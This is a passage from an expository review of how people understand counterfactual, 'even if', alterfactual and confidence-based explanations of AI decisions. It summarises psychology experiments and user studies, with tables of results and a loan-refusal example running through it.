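Löfström and colleagues call alternative explanations "particularly human-friendly" because they mirror human reasoning. Christoph Molnar makes the same claim in his textbook on interpretable machine learning. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, attribute the idea to two 2019 papers, one by Ruth Byrne and one by Tim Miller. The argument is that people who ask "why?" usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another, and a counterfactual answers that question directly.

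People think about alternatives in everyday life, and psychologists have studied this for over forty years. It doesn't automatically follow that explanations made from alternatives help people to understand a model or act on its output, and few researchers have checked whether they do. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, cite a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations, of which only 21% included any test on users.

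### Which alternatives people imagine

Experimental research on the subject began around 1982, when Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the "simulation heuristic". According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, they suggested that people imagine a different past by removing something unlikely, adding something unlikely, or swapping one event for another that was equally likely. People prefer the first, probably because it is the easiest to imagine. For example, someone who has an accident after taking an unusual route home tends to think "if only I had taken my usual route".

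Later experiments also found that people imagine changing events they could have controlled more often than events they couldn't, and actions more often than failures to act. They tend to change the most recent of several unconnected events, but the first if each event caused the next.

The algorithms described earlier choose counterfactuals by distance instead. Suppose $3,000 of our loan applicant's debt comes from a car repair last month. Because the repair was unusual and recent, the applicant may well think "if only the car hadn't broken down". But without the repair the probability of refusal would have been 0.563, and the bank would still have refused. The algorithms search for the nearest counterfactual without considering where the debt came from.

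People also seldom alter continuous quantities. Warren and colleagues point out that when people imagine how an accident could have been avoided, they do not spontaneously change variables such as time or speed. But income and debt, the only two features in the loan model, are both continuous.

Some methods come closer to how people reason. Searching only permitted changes favours things a person can control. PIECE, the image method by Kenny and Keane, replaces exceptional values with expected ones, much as people do when they imagine having taken the usual route. But PIECE looks for values that are exceptional for the *other* class. A debt of $20,000 might be exceptional among accepted customers even if it is normal for this applicant.

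### Two possibilities in mind

According to Byrne's influential account, when people hear a counterfactual such as "if you had earned $5,000 more, you would have got the loan", they think of two possibilities from the start: the higher income with the loan, and the actual income with the refusal. When they hear "you were refused because your income was low", they first think only of the actual situation, although they can go on to consider others.

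Two kinds of evidence support this. In eye-tracking experiments, people who heard a causal statement looked at a single picture, while those who heard a counterfactual looked at several. People also draw different inferences. When they learn that he did not catch the ball, they more often conclude that he did not jump if they first heard "if he had jumped, he would have caught the ball" than if they heard "if he jumped, he caught the ball".

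A counterfactual therefore includes a comparison between two possibilities, which could help someone see what a feature does. But holding both in mind takes effort, and people don't always choose to do it. Warren and colleagues report that people who reflect on an imagined bad event come up with twice as many causal explanations as counterfactual thoughts. A bank that wanted only to copy the most common form of everyday explanation would give a causal explanation rather than a counterfactual.

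"Even if" sentences also bring two possibilities to mind, but with the same outcome in both. For "even if he had jumped, he would not have caught the ball", people think of him missing the ball with a jump and without one, so the jump seems to have little to do with the miss. People who hear this sentence and learn that he missed the ball rarely conclude that he jumped. They draw that conclusion more often from "if he jumped, he did not catch the ball".

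### What "even if" does to judgements and feelings

*Semifactual “even if” thinking* (McCloy and Byrne, 2002) was the first systematic comparison of "if only" and "even if" thoughts. In its first experiment, 367 students at Trinity College Dublin imagined being an Olympic runner with a sprained ankle. The runner chooses a well-known painkiller over a newer one, suffers its side effects, and finishes fourth, a tenth of a second short of a bronze medal.

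McCloy and Byrne then told some students that athletes who took the newer drug had no side effects, told others that those athletes had the same side effects, and told the rest nothing about them. In each of these groups, some students completed a sentence beginning "if only", some completed one beginning "even if", and some completed neither. All the students then rated how much the choice of drug had caused the failure, how much they regretted the choice, how bad they felt about the result, and how much they blamed themselves. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 9.

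| Condition | Cause | Regret | Feeling bad | Self-blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed "even if" | 4.82 | 5.29 | 6.68 | 4.85 |
| Completed "if only" | 5.23 | 5.36 | 7.29 | 5.35 |
| Completed neither | 5.67 | 5.88 | 7.30 | 5.25 |
| Newer drug: same side effects | 4.26 | 4.08 | 7.07 | 4.99 |
| Newer drug: no side effects | 6.23 | 6.78 | 7.06 | 5.25 |
| Newer drug: no information | 5.25 | 5.73 | 7.16 | 5.24 |

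Completing "even if" significantly lowered the ratings for cause and for feeling bad, compared with completing neither sentence. Completing "if only" had no significant effect on any rating. McCloy and Byrne suggest the task was too open, since students could wish away the injury instead of the choice of drug.

The information about the other athletes had larger effects. Learning that the newer drug had the same side effects lowered the ratings for cause and regret, and learning that it had none raised both. Neither piece of information changed how bad the students felt about the result.

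Kenny and Keane cite the experiment as a reason to use semi-factuals when giving people bad news, such as a loan refusal or a devastating diagnosis. A bank tells the applicant what would have happened, so its explanation is more like the information about the other athletes than like the unfinished sentences. If the results carry over, "even if you had earned $4,000 more, we would have refused you" might lessen the applicant's regret about not having earned more. But it would probably not make them feel much better about being refused, since only students who wrote their own "even if" thoughts felt less bad, and only by 0.6 points out of 9.

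The effect on judgements of cause supports the earlier worry that a semi-factual can make a feature look less important than it is. In Aryal and Keane's example, an "even if" statement weakens a farmer's belief that more fertiliser means higher yields. The students who gave the choice of drug a lower rating were right, because the other drug would have had the same side effects. But our applicant would be wrong to conclude something similar about income, because they would have been only $50 short of acceptance.

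In the second experiment, 117 students read about people who had allergic reactions to something they chose from a menu. In one version, Philip orders a sundae whose chocolate ice cream gives him a rash. Of the two sundaes he turned down, one also contained chocolate ice cream and the other did not. When exactly one of the rejected dishes would have been safe, 58% of "if only" thoughts were about the safe dish and 8% about the unsafe one. For "even if" thoughts, 54% were about the unsafe dish and 15% about the safe one. People therefore use the two phrases as XAI researchers assume.

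When every dish on the menu contained the harmful ingredient, 64% of "if only" thoughts changed a fact of the situation, as in "if only I wasn't allergic to vanilla ice cream". Many recourse methods would exclude such a change because nobody can act on it. People evidently use "if only" to express regret as well as to plan.

These experiments also differ from a real loan refusal because the students were imagining somebody else's misfortune. The Open Encyclopedia describes a 2007 study by Girotto and colleagues in which readers of a story tended to imagine changing the main character's controllable actions, while people who had been in the situation themselves more often imagined changing outside factors. A refused applicant might therefore think "if only the bank were less strict", which changes the threshold rather than any of the applicant's features.

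### Predicting what the model will do

One way to measure understanding is to show people a model's decisions with explanations and then ask them to predict new decisions. Warren and colleagues did this in 2022 with SafeLimit, an invented app that judges whether somebody has drunk too much to drive. It uses five features: weight, sex, units of alcohol, drinking time, and whether the person has eaten.

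The 127 participants first predicted 40 decisions, and after each one they saw the right answer with one of three messages. The counterfactual group read, for example, that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. The causal group read "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units", and the control group read only "John is over the limit". Everyone then predicted another 40 decisions without feedback.

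| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction (out of 40) | Trust (out of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Control | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group predicted significantly better than the control group, by about two more correct answers in 40. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from the causal group's. On satisfaction and trust, the counterfactual group scored much higher than the causal group but not significantly higher than the control group. If we asked people only which explanations they liked, we would greatly overestimate how much more they learn from counterfactual explanations than from causal ones. The earlier user tests of semi-factuals, by Kenny and Huang and by Aryal and Keane, measured only such opinions.

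The type of feature also mattered. From the first 40 cases to the second 40, people improved on questions about sex and eating, which have two values each, but not on questions about weight, units or drinking time. This happened in all three groups, so the improvement seems to come from practice rather than the explanations. The difference between features may be due to their number of values rather than their type, because accuracy fell as the number of values rose, up to 60 for drinking time.

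The doctoral thesis *User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI* (2024) includes this experiment and two later ones, with 136 and 211 people, and reaches the same general conclusions. It proposes a method whose counterfactuals always refer to categories. For our applicant, the method might produce "if your income had been medium instead of low". That is easier to remember than a rise from $40,000 to $44,050, but the applicant would no longer know how much more to earn.

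Byrne's group then ran four more experiments, with 720 participants in all. Each person read 16 explained decisions, rated how helpful each explanation was, and then judged 16 new cases. Half the participants used the drink-driving app. The other half used an app that classified chemicals as safe or unsafe to handle, with the same numbers and hidden rule but unfamiliar feature names. In two of the experiments, the researchers reversed every decision and explanation, so the app was always wrong.

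| The app's decisions | What people had to do | Agreement with the app: alcohol | Agreement with the app: chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Predict the app's decision | 66% | 56% |
| Correct | Make their own decision | 63% | 57% |
| Wrong | Predict the app's decision | 42% | 52% |
| Wrong | Make their own decision | 43% | 53% |

In the first experiment, people rated counterfactuals as more helpful than causal explanations but predicted the app's decisions equally well with either. Byrne describes this result in the conference talk *How people understand counterfactual explanations for decisions by AI systems*, saying that people's preferences do not fully align with the accuracy of their predictions.

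Knowing the subject made more difference than the wording of the explanations. After 16 explained decisions, people predicted the unfamiliar chemical app's decisions only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. When the drink-driving app was wrong, they agreed with it less than half the time, because they relied on what they already knew about alcohol. A loan applicant usually gets one explanation instead of 16, and may know little about how banks assess risk.

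Conversely, *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) reports that a study by Wang and Yin found that counterfactuals helped people predict an AI's decisions but did not reliably increase their confidence or trust. *From Facts to Foils* (2025) compares counterfactual and causal explanations for automated homes and offices. In situations where the user could change nothing relevant, the two explanations differed only in their wording.

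### Making better decisions

An applicant needs to decide what to do, such as whether to apply again, rather than predict the bank's decisions about other people. The second experiment by Byrne's group comes closer to this. People imagined that the new cases described themselves and decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical. This time, those who had read counterfactuals agreed with the correct app more often than those who had read causal explanations.

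But the advantage depended on the outcome. Counterfactuals worked better when the person was under the limit or the chemical was safe, while causal explanations worked better when the outcome was bad. The researchers suggest that explanations have more effect when they mention the bad outcome. The counterfactual "if you had skipped dinner, you would have been over the limit" mentions it, as does the causal explanation "you were over the limit because you skipped dinner".

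This casts doubt on the usual advice in XAI to give counterfactuals to people who have been refused. On this evidence, "we refused you because your debt is high" might guide a refused applicant better than "if your debt had been lower, we would have accepted you". But the result comes from only eight cases of each kind, and no one in the experiment was trying to reverse a decision. An applicant who wants to know how much debt to pay off still needs the counterfactual.

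An explanation can also worsen people's decisions by making them trust a model too much. Warren and colleagues describe a study of a simulated app that recommended insulin doses. People who read contrastive rules, which explain why the app recommended one dose instead of another, said they understood the app better. But they were no better at predicting its advice, and they tended to follow it even when it was wrong.

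Röber and colleagues tested decisions more directly in 2026. Their 236 participants estimated house prices with the help of an AI model and received either no explanation, a list of feature importance scores, an ordinary counterfactual, or an "interval" counterfactual, which gives a range for each feature. For our applicant, an interval counterfactual might be "if you had earned between $45,000 and $55,000 and owed between $15,000 and $20,000, you would have got the loan". Every combination within those ranges leads to acceptance.

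In the first of the experiment's three parts, participants saw the model's prediction and the explanation, and estimated the house's true price. Only the interval group did significantly better than the group without explanations. In the second part, they saw only the house and estimated both its price and the model's prediction, and no group did better than any other. In the third, they chose between the model's estimate and their own. The interval group chose the model's estimate more often than the group without explanations, but not when the researchers hid three of the ten features.

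Röber and colleagues found no significant differences between the three types of explanation, which supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that interval explanations are clearly superior. Ordinary counterfactuals narrowly missed significance in the first part (p = 0.079), so the difference between the explanations that worked and those that didn't may be small. The first part measured how close people came to the true price while they could see the model's prediction. Someone who moved their estimate towards that prediction would score well without understanding the model. Participants made larger errors on their own than when they followed the model, so relying on it more was a good decision here, but it would not have been with a worse model.

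Explanations that offer alternatives are therefore human-friendly more in their form than in their effects. People think in terms of "if only" and "even if", use the two phrases for different purposes, and tend to like counterfactuals. But the changes an algorithm selects are often not the ones people would think of, and the gains in understanding are small, sometimes no larger than those from a plain "because" explanation.

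### Explanations that change only what doesn't matter

If explanations helped because they resemble everyday thought, less familiar kinds should help less. Mertes and colleagues tested one such kind, the alterfactual explanation, which changes irrelevant features as much as possible. Their example is "no matter what your gender is, the decision would not change". They argue that this shows directly that gender is irrelevant, which a counterfactual about income cannot do.

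Formally, an alterfactual for an instance *x* is the alternative *a* that maximises the distance d(x, a) while keeping the same prediction and the same distance to the decision boundary *B*:

M(a) = M(x) and d(a, B) = d(x, B)

In the loan model, changing the applicant's age by fifty years meets both conditions, because the model ignores age. But adding $1,000,000 of income and $2,000,000 of debt also meets them, because their effects cancel out. So the formula also allows changes to features that strongly affect the prediction. Mertes and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged distance doesn't guarantee that only irrelevant features have changed, though they found it a good indicator in practice.

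One neural network classified shoes as ankle boots or sneakers, and a second generated the explanations. An alterfactual might change a boot's colour or the width of its shaft, while a counterfactual would remove the shaft. Each of the 131 participants, aged 18 to 29, predicted the classifier's decision on eight images, half of which it had got wrong. One group saw no explanations, one saw counterfactuals, one alterfactuals, and one both.

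The two groups that saw alterfactuals predicted significantly better than the other two. The difference between alterfactuals alone and counterfactuals alone was half a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect. Yet the three groups with explanations were about equally satisfied, averaging between 3.54 and 3.65 on a five-point scale. No group was better at identifying which features the classifier used.

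In an earlier study by the same group, which used a made-up classifier and numerical features, alterfactuals had the opposite effects. They helped people identify the relevant features but made no substantial difference to predictions. Mertes and colleagues suggest that people already know what distinguishes boots from sneakers, which left little room for improvement in identifying the relevant features in the later study.

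Participants may also have predicted well because the explanations revealed the answers. They saw each explanation before they predicted the decision, and an alterfactual is designed to look like a typical member of the class the classifier chose. Somebody who saw a generated picture of a boot could guess "boot" without knowing why the classifier chose it. A counterfactual shows a class the classifier did not choose, which is a harder hint to use. Predicting new images without explanations, as in the drink-driving experiments, would have been a better test of what people had learned.

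### Explaining a probability instead of a decision

In all these experiments, the explanations were about decisions, categories or prices. The distinction between semi-factual and super-factual depends on whether a probability rises or falls while the decision stays the same. Everyday "if only" and "even if" thoughts have no obvious equivalent, since the runner, for example, either wins a medal or doesn't. Psychologists call a counterfactual "upward" if it imagines a better outcome and "downward" if it imagines a worse one. "If you had owed $10,000 more, refusal would have been even more probable" is neither, because the outcome is still refusal.

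Le, Miller and colleagues (2023) come closest to testing this in *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals*. They adapted Russell's (2019) counterfactual search to find changes that raise or lower a model's confidence without changing the predicted class. They measure confidence as the highest class probability minus the second highest. For our applicant, this is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, which is twice the margin. A change that lowers confidence is therefore semi-factual in the threshold scheme, and one that raises it is super-factual.

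In one example, the model predicts that a service worker earns less than $50,000, with a confidence of 57.8%. If the same person were a manager, the prediction would stay the same but the confidence would fall to 30.1%. The corresponding probability would drop from about 0.79 to 0.65.

Le and colleagues recruited 180 people, half for a model that predicted income and half for a model that predicted whether employees would leave their jobs. Each participant answered ten questions, each time choosing which of three people the model would be most confident about. A third saw no explanations, a third saw tables of examples like the one above, and a third saw graphs of how confidence changed with one feature. Both types of explanation clearly improved participants' scores and their trust in the model, and scores did not differ significantly between tables and graphs.

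The group without explanations saw no confidence figures, so it had little information to use. The study therefore shows that people can use information about shifts in probability, but it does not show that alternatives are the best way to present it. A simple list of the model's weights might have worked as well.

Le and colleagues asked participants to explain each answer and sorted the replies. Most of the classified replies about numerical features were correct. But in 50 of the 62 wrong ones, the participant had the trend backwards, for instance thinking that confidence rose as a feature increased, when in fact it fell. Someone who got the trend backwards for a loan decision would mistake a semi-factual for a super-factual, and might conclude that a pay rise makes refusal more likely.

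Other participants relied on the nearest example instead of the trend. One table showed that the model was highly confident that an employee earning a daily rate of 400 would leave. The answer choices were employees on 200, 201 and 247. One participant chose 247 because it was closest to 400, although the examples showed that lower pay made the model more confident. Many people who had graphs were unwilling to extend a line beyond the values shown. These results give a bank reason to state the direction of the trend in words and to show the probability at the income the applicant expects to have.

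Le and colleagues did not compare changes that raise confidence with changes that lower it, and no published experiment appears to have tested super-factuals as a separate type. In AIhub's interview *Counterfactual explanations in explainable AI* (2023), the researcher Ulrike Kuhl describes experiments in which people performed better with upward counterfactuals, possibly because these pointed the same way as the user's goal. If that explanation is right, a super-factual should suit an accepted applicant who wants to make approval more certain, while a refused applicant should benefit more from a semi-factual or a counterfactual.
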